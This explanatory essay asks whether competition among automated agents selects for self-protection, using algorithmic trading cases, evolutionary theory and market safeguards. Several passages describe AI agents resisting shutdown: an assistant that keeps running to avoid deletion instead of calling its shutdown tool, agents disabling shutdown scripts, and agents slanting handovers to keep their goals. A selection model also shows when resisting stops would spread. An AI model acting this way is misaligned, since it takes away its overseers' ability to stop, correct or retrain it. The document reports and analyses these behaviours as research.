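# Do competitive markets make automated agents protect themselves? Evidence from algorithmic trading and AI agents

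## What does it mean for an automated agent to protect itself?

Algorithmic trading is trading in which a computer program decides the timing, price or size of orders with little or no human action. Professional trading without computer algorithms is now an exception, according to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the European Union's securities markets authority. Trading programs have competed against each other for decades, and firms put more money behind the programs that make money. Some AI researchers worry that this sort of competition will favour AI agents that resist being switched off. The trading record is one place to check that worry, but doing so requires a careful definition of what "protecting itself" could mean for software.

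On 6 May 2010, the day of the "flash crash", US share prices plunged and then largely recovered within the hour. During the fall, automated systems at market makers (traders who continuously offer both to buy and to sell) stopped trading. They were designed to do this when prices moved past thresholds that the firms had set in advance, according to The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* (2010). People then had to decide whether to restart. They considered whether the prices might be bad data and how the moves had affected their risk limits and the day's profits, according to official findings quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

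On 1 August 2012 an order router at the US broker Knight Capital malfunctioned and kept running, sending millions of unwanted orders over about 45 minutes while staff looked for the fault. The firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router in such a case (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013).

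The market makers' programs protected their owners by stopping, whereas Knight's router kept going and ruined its owner. Nobody had programmed the router to keep itself running. It kept going because old code on one server had lost the count used to detect when an order was complete.

### Capital, strategy, process, goal

At least four things might survive or perish when a trading program gets into trouble, and they don't share a fate.

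The owner's capital is the money that the program puts at risk. The strategy is the method of trading. ESMA defines it as decision logic that pursues a defined objective, such as market making, and that one or more algorithms carry out. The process is one copy of the code running on one machine. Knight's router ran on eight servers, and seven of them handled the morning's orders correctly at first, so switching off the faulty copy would have left seven running. The goal is what the program is supposed to achieve, which for Knight's router was filling customers' orders.

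When a firm halts a program at a loss limit, it ends the process to save its capital. The strategy is still stored on disk and can run again the next day. If the firm finds that a strategy no longer makes money, it drops the strategy, again to save its capital. In either case, no one at the firm has a reason to care about the process for its own sake.

The distinction between process and goal matters more for AI agents because developers can retrain an agent, which changes its goal but leaves it running. An agent that aims to preserve its goal might object to retraining but accept deletion if its successor had the same goal. An agent that aims to keep running would prefer retraining to deletion.

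### A small order book

An exchange keeps a list, the order book, of everyone's standing offers to buy and to sell. Here is an invented one for a single share:

| | Price | Shares | Whose offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers to sell | $10.08 | 300 | others |
| | $10.03 | 200 | others |
| | $10.01 | 400 | market maker |
| Offers to buy | $9.99 | 400 | market maker |
| | $9.97 | 200 | others |
| | $9.90 | 300 | others |

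Someone who wants to buy at once pays the lowest selling price, $10.01. Someone who wants to sell at once gets the highest buying price, $9.99. If one buyer and one seller each trade 400 shares, the market maker has bought and sold 400 shares and earned two cents on each, or $8.

Liquidity is how much people can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much. Suppose an investor sells 500 shares at once. The market maker buys 400 at $9.99, the next buyer takes 100 at $9.97, and the investor collects $4,993. If the market maker's program withdraws its offers to buy just before the sale, the investor instead sells 200 shares at $9.97 and 300 at $9.90, and collects $4,964. The last price is then nine cents below the original best bid instead of two. The market maker has avoided buying into a falling market, but its withdrawal has cost the investor $29. Economists call a cost that falls on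 someone other than whoever causes it an externality.

Suppose news raises the share's value to $10.20. The market maker's offer to sell 400 shares at $10.01 is now a stale quote, an offer still standing at a price that new information has made wrong. If another trader accepts it before the market maker cancels it, that trader pays $4,004 for shares worth $4,080. The market maker loses $76 and needs nine and a half of those $8 round trips to earn it back.

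That is the sense in which a market is adversarial: one trader's mistake is another's profit. Nobody has to wish anybody harm. It's enough that many firms run programs which look for wrong prices, and that the order book shows the offer to all of them at once. (Trading as a whole isn't a zero-sum affair. The investor who sold 500 shares may have been quite happy to pay a few cents to get cash immediately.)

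Knight had learned this from a loss less than a year before its router failed. The SEC found that in October 2011 one of Knight's market-making desks used test data in a weekend disaster-recovery exercise, then mistakenly kept generating quotes from that data when trading opened on Monday. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million, most of it presumably to whoever traded against those quotes. Among other fixes, Knight changed the system to stop quoting after a single execution. However, a firm's mistake does not always simply transfer money to an alert rival. During the 2012 failure, the router's orders moved prices so much that some bystanders got worse prices than they otherwise would have, while others got better ones.

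Stale quotes also explain much of the demand for speed. High-frequency trading is algorithmic trading in which firms place and cancel orders within tiny fractions of a second. The Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014) noted that the term had no precise legal definition in the United States. European law does define it, and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reproduces the definition in *high-frequency algorithmic trading technique*. The definition has three parts: infrastructure built to cut delays, such as placing the firm's computers beside the exchange's; a system that starts, generates, routes or executes orders without human intervention in individual orders; and a large number of messages per day. The second part matters most for self-protection. If no person looks at individual orders, any safeguard against a bad one must already be in the software or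 act on the whole stream of orders at once.

### Four terms that are easy to run together

Self-protection here means any behaviour that shields an agent, its capital or its owner from loss. It is the broadest of the terms and includes stopping. Stopping is often a market maker's best protection, because a program with no offers in the order book cannot have a stale one. But cancelling orders does not undo earlier trades, so how much stopping protects a program depends on what it already holds. When Knight stopped its router, it owned about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short another $3.15 billion, on which it would lose money if prices rose.

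Self-preservation is narrower. *SURVAIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for AI agents, defines it as anything an agent does to block, delay or undo a decision to shut it down, replace it, restrict it or retrain it. The definition deliberately makes no claim about intent, so it includes an agent that keeps itself running only because it can't finish its task otherwise. It excludes agents that check the facts first or try a legitimate, less drastic fix, agents that refuse to take part in the scenario at all, and agents that do poor work throughout.

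*A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) uses a broader definition. Its scoring instructions also count an agent's efforts to maintain its values or goals against the wishes of its users or developers, including putting the continuity of its own goal ahead of what the user wants. The difference is mostly one of emphasis, since the narrower definition already covers resisting retraining, but it can change whether a behavior counts as self-protection. For example, an agent might hand its work over to a replacement when asked, but secretly slant the handover so that the replacement keeps pursuing the original agent's priorities. Only the broader definition counts this as self-protection, because the agent preserves its goal while giving up its own process.

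Shutdown resistance is the part of self-preservation that consists of acting against an instruction or mechanism to stop. Pleading to keep one's access to a database is self-preservation but not shutdown resistance. Rewriting the script that would switch one off is both. (Zhang and colleagues treat the two terms as different names for the same phenomenon. For trading programs it helps to keep them apart, because the legal and engineering effort in markets has gone almost entirely into stopping.)

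Stoppability is how quickly and completely the people responsible for an agent can halt it. It depends on the whole arrangement around the agent, so it can be low even when the agent does nothing to resist. In Knight's case, staff tried to fix the problem by removing new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This activated the old, defective code on those servers too, and even more orders went wrong. The staff had misdiagnosed the problem while under pressure and without a written procedure to follow, but someone watching only the orders could have mistaken the extra errors for resistance by the program.

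The following cases show that the terms vary independently. The last two are invented, though Zhang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which AI agents disabled a shutdown script.

| Case | Self-protection | Self-preservation | Shutdown resistance | Stoppability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market maker's program that pauses after a price jump | Strong | None | None | High |
| Knight's router in 2012 | Almost none | None | None | Low |
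| AI agent that argues against its retraining but stops when told | Weak | Some | None | High |
| AI agent that disables its shutdown script, on a machine its staff can unplug | Of itself, not its owner | Strong | Strong | Still high |

Most recent experiments on AI agents concern LLM agents. An LLM agent is a large language model (a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it) that someone has given tools and a task, and that acts over several steps. A model that only produces text can at most ask its users not to turn it off, as Zhang and colleagues point out, whereas an agent with tools can act to keep itself running. In one of their scenarios, an AI research assistant learns that stopping for a security update will mean its permanent deletion. The assistant announces that it will keep running in the background, and never calls the shutdown tool. This is self-preservation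 by their definition. It is less clearly shutdown resistance, since the administrator had left the decision to the assistant.

The administrator in that scenario is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. For a trading program the principal is normally the firm that runs it, but there can be several layers. For small investors in India who trade through outside suppliers' software, *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), issued by the market regulator SEBI, makes the broker the principal and the algorithm's supplier the broker's agent. SEBI (2025) postponed the rules, which came fully into force on 1 April 2026. Who the principal is matters because self-preservation is a problem of loyalty. A program that keeps running against its principal's wishes overrides a decision that belongs to the principal, which is more serious than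 the nuisance it may cause by stopping against those wishes.

### Who can stop a trading program

The first line of defense is the program's own safeguards. Some strategies in one of Knight's trading groups shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit, but the router had no equivalent safeguard.

European rules, in a chapter on the *Resilience of Trading Systems*, require the firm that runs the program to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every exchange it is connected to. This function is called a kill switch. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. Without that knowledge, it would have to cancel everything or guess which orders to cancel. If the software comes from an outside supplier, ESMA expects the firm to be able to suspend or terminate the trading without the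 supplier's consent.

Many traders reach the exchange through a broker, which can block them. In the US, the SEC generally requires the broker to keep its automatic risk controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so a customer with a fast program can't quietly loosen them.

The FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* requires trading venues to be able to suspend a member's or a single trader's access. They must also be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders when the member asks because its own systems can't delete them, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension. In India, each algorithmic order carries an identifier, and SEBI's rules allow the exchange to block one algorithm's orders without affecting the rest of the broker's business.

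A clearing house stands between buyer and seller and guarantees the trade, and clearing members are the firms that deal with it directly. These organisations would bear the cost if a trader could not pay. A clearing member or the regulator can ask the exchange for a suspension, and so can the clearing house if its rules provide for it.

An exchange can stop a program from trading there by cancelling its orders and refusing new ones. The program may keep running on the firm's server and sending messages that the exchange rejects, but blocking its orders is enough for the market. The exchange can do this without the program's cooperation, whereas the research assistant in the test by Zhang and colleagues had to call the shutdown tool itself.

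## What does competition between traders select for?

Knight's router kept running by accident. A trait can also spread through a population without anyone intending it, as long as whatever has the trait leaves more copies. The biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions, and a population evolves while all three hold. Individuals must differ (variation), the differences must affect how many survive and reproduce (differential propagation), and offspring must tend to resemble their parents in these differences (heredity).

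Lewontin noted that selection can work through any mechanism of inheritance, including a cultural one, so it doesn't require genes. It can also occur when individuals aren't competing for something scarce. Two strains of bacteria with more food than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster.

Trading programs meet all three conditions. They vary a great deal because each can do only a narrow job, according to Foresight's *An ecological perspective on the future of computer trading*, a 2011 review for the British government. They have heredity, since a program is a file that a firm can copy exactly. They also propagate at different rates. In *Market force, ecology, and evolution*, J. Doyne Farmer compared a trading strategy to a species and the capital behind it to the population. A strategy can therefore multiply without any new copies of its code if its owner doubles the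 money it trades with. When the owner closes a losing strategy, its population falls to zero. Farmer was writing in 2000 from experience, since his firm, Prediction Company, left its trading decisions entirely to programs it had developed by trial and error.

Strategies also spread between firms. Foresight's *The evolution of algorithmic classes* describes a strategy's typical life cycle. A few traders, often at small specialist firms, find an opportunity and make a lot of money from it. Others adopt versions of the strategy. Larger firms arrive with better technology, profits shrink, and often only a few big companies remain. The strategy then changes to fit the new circumstances or dies out.

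Competition among high-frequency trading firms evidently selects for speed. *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* found that the fastest firms captured more of the profitable trades, while new entrants were typically slower, earned less and were more likely to leave the industry.

### Survival without intention

Economists used this kind of argument long before trading programs existed. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian argued that firms survive by making profits, whatever their reasons for acting as they do. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has gas stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might credit them with foresight. Alchian compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and profit to natural selection.

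In 1953, Milton Friedman drew the stronger conclusion that economists could assume firms maximise returns, even if no manager does the calculation. He argued that a business prospers when its behaviour happens to match the informed pursuit of maximum returns. Otherwise it loses resources and survives only if outsiders keep adding more. The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley quote this argument in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008).

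Alchian claimed less than this. A firm only has to make a profit, which means doing better than its actual rivals, even if they all perform poorly. One consequence, which Blume and Easley (2007) spell out in *Market Competition and Selection*, is that selection can only work on behaviour that someone is already trying. So however useful it might be for a program to resist being stopped, that behaviour can't spread if no program does it.

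Alchian also warned against treating survival as proof of skill. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, with each pair playing until both players have again won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A trading firm that tries thousands of strategies should expect some long winning streaks from strategies with no merit.

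### How much to bet

Suppose a trader can repeatedly bet any fraction of her wealth at even money, and she wins 60% of the time. What fraction should she bet?

If she stakes a fraction *f*, a win multiplies her wealth by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. The order of wins and losses makes no difference. Over many rounds the share of wins approaches 60%, so the logarithm of her wealth grows per round by about

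*g*(*f*) = 0.6 ln(1 + *f*) + 0.4 ln(1 − *f*).

This is largest when 0.6/(1 + *f*) = 0.4/(1 − *f*), which gives *f* = 0.2. Here is how that stake compares with some others:

| Share of wealth staked | Growth of average wealth per round | Long-run growth per round | $1,000 after 60 wins and 40 losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 0.9% | $2,400 |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% | $7,490 |
| 50% | 10% | −3.3% | $33 |
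| 100% | 20% | Total loss | $0 |

The 50% row is correct, though it looks like a mistake. Among a huge number of people who each start with $1,000 and stake half their wealth every round, the average after 100 rounds is about $13.8 million. A few extraordinarily lucky people account for nearly all of it. To come out ahead, a player needs at least 64 wins in 100, which happens about one time in four. Over 1,000 rounds she needs 631 wins, and her chance falls to about one in forty. Any stake above about 39% shrinks her wealth in the long run, even though every bet is in her favour.

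Gamblers know the 20% stake as the Kelly rule. Blume and Easley proved in 1992 that something very like it applies in markets, where the "odds" are prices that depend on what everyone else is doing. They showed that wealth moves towards the trader whose rule gives the highest expected growth rate of her share of total wealth. If one trader's rule beats all others by that measure, she eventually owns everything, and prices settle where they would if she were the only trader.

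A rational trader can lose her share of the market to a less rational rival whose wealth compounds faster. She may sensibly prefer steadier returns, or prefer to spend more of her money now, even if her wealth grows more slowly as a result.

So market selection penalises traders for risking ruin as well as for low expected profit. This favours protecting capital, but only up to a point, since the trader who stakes 5% is very safe and still falls far behind the one who stakes 20%. Owners also don't necessarily want their firm to last as long as possible. Blume and Easley report a result by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner that firms maximising the expected value of their dividends, discounted for delay, almost surely fail in finite time. These firms pay out whatever they hold above a certain level, and eventually a run of losses uses up the rest. Firms that keep more cash can last indefinitely,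 but their dividends are worth less to their owners.

### Why reckless traders are still around

De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991) argued in *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* that markets need not eliminate traders who overbet, even if overbetting can ruin them. The noise traders in their model misjudge how much returns vary and so take too much risk, which can earn them higher expected returns than rational investors. The probability that these noise traders eventually hold a high share of all wealth in the model is close to one.

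Blume and Easley object that the model takes prices as given, so the noise traders never really trade against anyone. If they came to dominate a real market, prices would reflect their mistakes and better-informed traders could profit from them. Blume and Easley also find an error in the argument that noise traders can survive as a group even though no individual one does. The argument lets the number of traders go to infinity before time does. This order matters in the even-money bet, because in an infinite crowd of people staking half their wealth, somebody is always on an extraordinarily lucky streak and the crowd's total wealth grows by 10% a round, whereas in any finite crowd the streaks eventually run out.

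I think Blume and Easley have the stronger argument for markets where a fixed set of traders can bet on anything.

Real markets differ on both counts. New reckless traders keep arriving, and informed traders often cannot bet against a particular mistake. Blume and Easley construct a market of this kind, in which an over-optimistic trader saves more than a well-informed one and gradually drives her out.

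Pay can also reward risk that selection would otherwise remove. Take a trader who manages $1 million, faces the same 60% bet and receives a tenth of any gain but bears none of the losses. Staking 20% of the fund earns her an expected bonus of $12,000 on the next round, and staking 50% earns her $30,000. Even if the bet won only 40% of the time, the 50% stake would earn her an expected $20,000. If the fund fails, she keeps her past bonuses and may well find another fund. Limited liability gives a firm's owners a similar incentive, because they can lose no more than they invested and lenders bear the rest.

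Selection is also limited because a strategy's success changes the market. *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* (Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer, 2020) simulated a market with three strategies. Value investors bought shares that looked cheap given their dividends, trend followers bought what had been rising, and noise traders acted mostly at random. Each strategy earned less as more money followed it, so none could stay ahead permanently. On average the market drifted towards a mix in which all three earned about 2% a year, but chance kept moving it away from that mix, often far away, even after 200 simulated years.

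Selection in such a market is also very slow. Scholl and colleagues measure performance by the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its standard deviation. Telling a strategy with an annual ratio of 0.6 from one with 0.5, at a significance of two standard deviations, takes (2/0.1)² = 400 years of data. Fast trading programs can take far less time to tell apart, since the same formula gives one year when their ratios differ by 2. Selection should therefore be much faster among high-frequency programs than among pension funds, at least for traits that affect profits every day.

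### What gets copied

Philosophers of biology distinguish replicators, which get copied, from interactors, which live or die in their environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* credits the distinction to David Hull. A deer's genes are replicators, and Hull treats the individual deer as an interactor.

For a trading program, the replicator is the code and the settings stored with it. The running process is an interactor, which trades, makes or loses money, and ends. When it ends, nothing heritable is lost as long as the firm has the file. Farmer's table of parallels between biology and finance has entries for the strategy, its written form, its actions and its capital, but none for a single running copy.

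The firm is also an interactor, and selection among firms can oppose selection inside them. Lewontin described a mutation in the mould *Aspergillus* whose abnormal particles crowd out the normal ones within a cell, although a mould with only abnormal particles dies. A trading desk that risks rare, large losses can similarly grow at its firm's expense. It receives more capital because it reports higher profits than the other desks in most years, but a single loss can eventually bankrupt the firm.

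Blume and Easley are wary of taking the biological metaphor this far. They find it "simply opaque" what the market counterpart of genetic transmission would be. Their objection is fair for markets in general, where wealth can change hands without anything being copied. It is weaker for software, because people at the firm do copy programs and decide when to do so.

### When would selection favour resisting a stop?

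*Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes a later version of Lewontin's conditions, from 1985, in which any single trait that meets all three may be expected to evolve. For resistance to being stopped to meet them, agents must differ in how they respond to a stop, those that obey must leave fewer copies than those that resist, and the copies must inherit the difference.

Suppose each agent has a probability *s* of receiving an order to stop in each generation. An agent that obeys loses a share *d* of the copies it would otherwise have left, while one that resists loses a share *k*, perhaps because its owner notices and scraps it. On average, obedient agents leave 1 − *sd* times as many copies as an agent that never receives the order, and resisters leave 1 − *sk* times as many, so resistance spreads only if *d* is greater than *k*.

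With *s* = 10%, *d* = 50% and *k* = 10%, the figures are 0.95 and 0.99. This small advantage compounds, so if 1% of agents resist at the start, about half do after 111 generations.

Lewontin reported a laboratory case with the same structure. Experimenters copied RNA molecules in a test tube and added a chemical that slows the copying. With the chemical, ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. At those rates, one ordinary molecule becomes about a thousand in 41 minutes, while one mutant becomes about 1.5 million. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so resistance brought no advantage.

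If a firm stops one run of a program but keeps the code and restarts it from the same file the next day, the program loses no copies. *d* is therefore zero, and resisting the stop gives the program no advantage, however often the firm stops its programs. If the firm also scraps any version that ignores a stop, resistance becomes less common.

Retirement is different, because a firm that permanently drops a strategy stops copying it. Even then, a process that keeps running on one server does little to preserve the strategy, since the firm decides what to copy and fund next. Firms keep strategies that make money or appear to. Ordinary trading code also lacks the variation that selection for resisting retirement would require, because a program that calculates quotes has no component that could detect or respond to a plan to retire it.

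The running process would matter more if an agent's learning existed only in the computer's memory, because stopping the process would erase it, though a firm can prevent this by saving regularly. It would also matter more if the agent launched and paid for its own copies, because stopping it would then stop the copying. Researchers disagree about how far AI agents will come to do this, and some have begun to simulate selection among them.

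Selection can, however, weaken a program's own safeguards without making it resist its owner. In a hypothetical example, a firm compares two versions of a market-making program, only one of which pauses after sudden price jumps. The version without the pause earns $1,000 a day more on 99 days out of 100, and loses $300,000 more on the remaining day. On average it earns about $2,000 a day less. But if the firm compares them for 20 trading days, it has an 82% chance of seeing no bad day, in which case it will give its capital to the version that doesn't pause. Over 250 days, about a trading year, that chance falls to 8%.

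## How do trading algorithms defend themselves?

The pause in that example is one of several defences that firms build into their trading programs. Most protect against a particular threat, and the oldest threat is a customer who knows more than the market maker.

### Better-informed customers

Someone who accepts a market maker's offer may need shares or cash, or may know something the market maker doesn't. Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, showed that this possibility alone can create a spread, the gap between the prices at which a market maker buys and sells. The market maker in their model has no costs, doesn't mind risk and expects to break even on every trade. It still can't buy and sell at the same price, because it has to recover from ordinary customers what it loses to informed ones.

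Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth $9.90 or $10.10. One customer in ten knows which, and the other nine buy or sell at random. If the market maker sells at $10.01 and buys at $9.99, it earns an average of one cent from each uninformed customer and loses nine cents to each informed one. With 200 customers, it breaks even, because it earns $1.80 from the 180 uninformed ones and loses $1.80 to the 20 informed ones. If half the customers were informed, it would have to sell at $10.05 and buy at $9.95 to break even.

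The market maker also learns from each trade. In the one-in-ten case, the chance that the share is worth $10.10 rises from 50% to 55% after one customer buys, and the break-even prices rise to $10.00 and about $10.02. Glosten and Milgrom had human dealers in mind, but a program can apply the same rule.

A wider spread lets the market maker keep trading only while uninformed customers will accept it. If they refuse to give up more than five cents, then once more than half of all customers are informed, no pair of prices breaks even and trading stops. Glosten and Milgrom found that such a shutdown can prolong itself. Trades would have revealed some of what the informed customers know. Without trades, the market maker can't learn it, and the market stays closed until the information gets out some other way or the informed customers leave. They pointed out that everyone could be better off if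 the market maker had to accept losses on some trades and could recoup them on others.

### Faster rivals

A market maker can also lose to traders who have no private information but react faster to public news. Suppose a program earns one cent a share on ordinary trades of 1,000 shares, or $10 a trade. When news moves the price, a rival trades against the program's outdated quote, and the program loses four cents a share, or $40, which is the profit from four ordinary trades.

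If a fraction *q* of the program's trades are hits like this, its average profit per trade in dollars is

10(1 − *q*) − 40*q* = 10 − 50*q*,

so it breaks even when one trade in five is a hit. If it moves each of its prices a cent further out, an ordinary trade earns $20, a hit costs $30, and it can withstand two hits in five. However, customers will then go to any rival with better prices. It would rather cancel the stale quote before anyone hits it.

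*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) explains why a market maker usually loses the race to cancel an outdated quote before another firm trades against it. Exchanges process messages one at a time, in order of arrival. When news breaks, the market maker's single cancellation competes with orders from every firm that wants to trade against the quote. If five firms are equally fast and one of them owns the quote, its cancellation arrives first only one time in five. Buying a faster connection improves those odds only until the other four firms buy one too.

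They also measured how this race developed. A futures contract in Chicago and a fund in New York both track the S&P 500 share index, and when one price moves before the other, a fast trader can profit from the gap. The median gap lasted 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit per unit traded hardly changed, so firms had to be much faster to earn the same money. One company spent an estimated $300 million on a straighter cable between the two cities, which cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13, but microwave links were soon faster. *Be grateful for drizzle* (MacKenzie, 2014) reports that by 2014 firms were also sending data between exchanges by laser, because heavy rain interrupted one of the faster kinds of radio link.

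Ordinary market data can't be used to count these races because it omits failed attempts to trade or cancel. In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (2021), Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill used every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including those from failed attempts, about the shares of 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015. They counted a race when at least two participants tried to take or cancel the same offer, at least one succeeded and at least one failed, and the messages came too close together for one participant to be reacting to the other.

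The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races took up 0.043 seconds of the trading day for each share but accounted for about 22% of trading volume. The average race was worth about £2. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that the prizes total about $5 billion a year across the world's share markets. Their estimates ranged from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending mainly on how close together messages must be to count as a race. They extrapolated from nine weeks at one exchange, so the total is best read as an order of magnitude. They also estimated that eliminating the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17%, because market makers would no longer have to charge for the risk of losing one.

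Attempts to trade won about 90% of the races and cancellations won about 10%. The 10% figure understates how well cancelling works as a defence. The average race contained about three attempts to trade and only 0.4 attempts to cancel, so in most races the quote's owner didn't try to cancel. The count also leaves out cases where the owner cancels before any rival goes for the quote.

The fastest firms used their speed more for attack than for defence. Six firms won 82% of the races. Four of them took about five times as much volume from other participants' quotes in races as they lost from their own. The other two took about two-thirds as much as they lost, and made 61% of the successful cancellations. Participants outside the top six had posted 58% of the volume taken in races.

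According to *Fast and slow cancellations and trader behavior*, traders cancelled about 5% of orders in 1990 and more than 94% in data from 2018, when about half of all quotes lasted less than half a second. Not all of these cancellations are defensive, since programs also cancel orders to change their prices. Cancellations can be very frustrating for large investors. MacKenzie retells the story of Brad Katsuyama, a trader at the Royal Bank of Canada, who would try to sell shares on several exchanges at once. His orders reached the nearest exchange first and went through in full, but by the time they reached the others, the offers to buy that he had seen on his screen were gone.

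How much a market maker needs this defence depends on the exchange's rules. Budish and colleagues proposed that exchanges collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then execute them together at a single price. A market maker would nearly always have time to cancel a stale quote. If it didn't, rivals who wanted the quote would have to outbid each other, which would push the price towards the share's new value.

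### Rivals who know that a trader must sell

A trader with a large position has a further problem if rivals find out that it must sell. *Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005) models how those rivals sell too, which drives the price down further, and buy back afterwards.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a fund must sell 100,000 shares. The price starts at $10 and drops by one cent for every 1,000 shares sold. If the fund sells alone and in secret, the price falls to $9 and the fund collects about $950,000. If a rival finds out and sells 100,000 shares of its own at the same pace, the price falls to $8 and each collects about $900,000. The rival then buys back its shares for about $850,000 as the price recovers to $9. It makes $50,000, the same amount its selling cost the fund.

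In the model, predation is profitable when the market is illiquid and the distressed trader's position is large compared with what other traders can buy. It is most intense when there are few predators. A trader can also profit by pushing a rival into distress. Brunnermeier and Pedersen offer mostly anecdotal evidence from real markets, such as press reports that banks sold the same assets as Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund in trouble in 1998.

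In their model, a safeguard can become a weakness. Some traders use stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when the price falls to a set level. If rivals can guess that level, they know when the selling will come. This gives a firm a competitive reason to avoid stop-loss orders, or at least to keep the level secret. It doesn't give a market maker a reason to keep quoting, because a market maker can cancel its quotes without committing to sell anything.

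Trading algorithms defend themselves mainly by concealing their orders. When a bank's program has to buy 100,000 Apple shares for an investor, it may split the order into as many as a thousand small ones, according to MacKenzie, who interviewed people in the industry. It usually sends them first to "dark pools", trading venues that don't display their order books. On ordinary exchanges, it may buy 100 shares at a time and try to make the orders look like those of many small investors. Some early versions were easy to spot because they sent an order exactly every 60 seconds. Split orders are now harder to detect, and MacKenzie found that even firms whose programs detect them may not know that their programs are doing so.

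Splitting orders is a kind of deception, but it is aimed at rivals. The investor set the goal, and the bank knows the full order. Hiding orders from the bank as well would be a different kind of behavior, and splitting orders does not cause it.

High-frequency firms mostly avoid forced sales by holding very little. MacKenzie reports that their designers usually want a program to end the day with no shares, which would leave it with nothing that anyone could force it to sell overnight.

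### False orders

Many fast programs predict prices from the balance between offers to buy and offers to sell. In spoofing, a trader exploits this by placing orders that he intends to cancel. According to *Cultures of high frequency trading*, which discusses the British trader Navinder Sarao, the false orders stand long enough to change what others expect but disappear before anyone can accept them. US prosecutors accused Sarao of spoofing, and he pleaded guilty in November 2016. *How Algorithms Interact*, a sociological study of automated trading, treats spoofing as one of the characteristic ways trading programs affect each other.

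The small order book from the start had orders to buy 900 shares and sell 900, so it was no help in predicting the next price move. Suppose a spoofer adds an order to buy 5,000 shares at $9.97. Buy orders now account for 87% of the shares in the book. A naive program predicts a rise and increases the price it will pay. The spoofer then sells to it and cancels the false order.

One possible filter counts no more than 400 shares of any single order. Offers to buy then make up only 59% of the book, and the prediction barely changes. But a large order may be genuine, and a spoofer can get around the limit by splitting a false order into small pieces. Another filter ignores orders until they have stood for some minimum time, but a program that waited half a second would miss about half of all quotes. Firms rarely publish their filters, so outsiders can't easily tell how well they work.

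A program may also learn to discount misleading orders without anyone programming it to. If a firm fits a statistical model to past order books and later prices, the model will give little weight to kinds of orders that usually disappeared without a price move. The model contains no rule about spoofing, and it may fail when spoofers change their methods.

### Safeguards inside the firm and at the exchange

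The remaining defences protect a firm whatever causes the trouble, including a fault in its own program. They operate at different points as a market-making program runs, and the law now requires some of them.

A trading program checks each price it receives. It may compare the price with the last one, confirm that the timestamp is recent, and look for the same price in a second data feed. If a check fails, the program withdraws its quotes. Knight lost money in 2011 by quoting on test data, which a check on the data's source could have prevented.

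Next, the program compares its holdings with a position limit, say 5,000 shares. A program that has bought 4,000 might lower both its buying and selling prices by a cent to attract buyers and put off sellers. At 5,000 it stops offering to buy but still offers to sell.

Self-trade prevention cancels one or both orders when a firm's order would trade against another of its own. Either the firm or the exchange may run this check. Self-trades can happen because large firms have several desks whose programs work independently, and Aquilina and colleagues treated desks within one firm as potential competitors for this reason. If one desk's program hits another's stale quote, the firm gains and loses the same $40, pays any fees, and may have to convince a regulator that it wasn't faking activity.

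After each trade, the program adds up its profits and losses, valuing the shares it still holds at the current price. If its daily loss limit were $2,000, 50 of those $40 losses in a row would make it cancel its orders and wait for a person to restart it. It would still hold its shares, though, and predatory traders hope it will sell them all at once.

A price-deviation pause can trigger before a trading program loses money. If the price moves by more than, say, 3% in five seconds, the program cancels its quotes, as many did on 6 May 2010. It does this whether the move comes from news, someone else's error or a broken data feed, since people can look into the cause while there are no quotes for others to trade against.

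The last safeguard runs on the exchange's computers and is most useful for options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price. One company's shares may have hundreds of options, with different prices and expiry dates, and a single piece of news can make a market maker's quotes for all of them out of date. Suppose a market maker quotes for 200 options, offering ten contracts of each, and each contract covers 100 shares. If every quote is wrong by four cents a share, the market maker loses $40 each time a rival trades against one, and $8,000 if rivals trade against all 200. The market maker can ask the exchange in advance to cancel all its quotes if it trades 50 contracts within a second. The exchange then cancels the other 195 quotes after five trades, which limits the loss to $200. The cancellation doesn't have to travel from the market maker's computer,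 so it avoids most of the race against rivals' orders. The market maker has to send a reset message before it can quote again.

| Defence | What it protects | Does the program stop? | Where the danger comes from | Written or learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider spread | Firm's capital | No | Better-informed customers | Written rule, often with numbers estimated from data |
| Cancelling stale quotes | Firm's capital | Briefly, until it posts new quotes | Faster rivals | Mostly written |
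| Splitting and hiding orders | Investor's capital | No | Rivals who detect a large order | Written, with timing often tuned on data |
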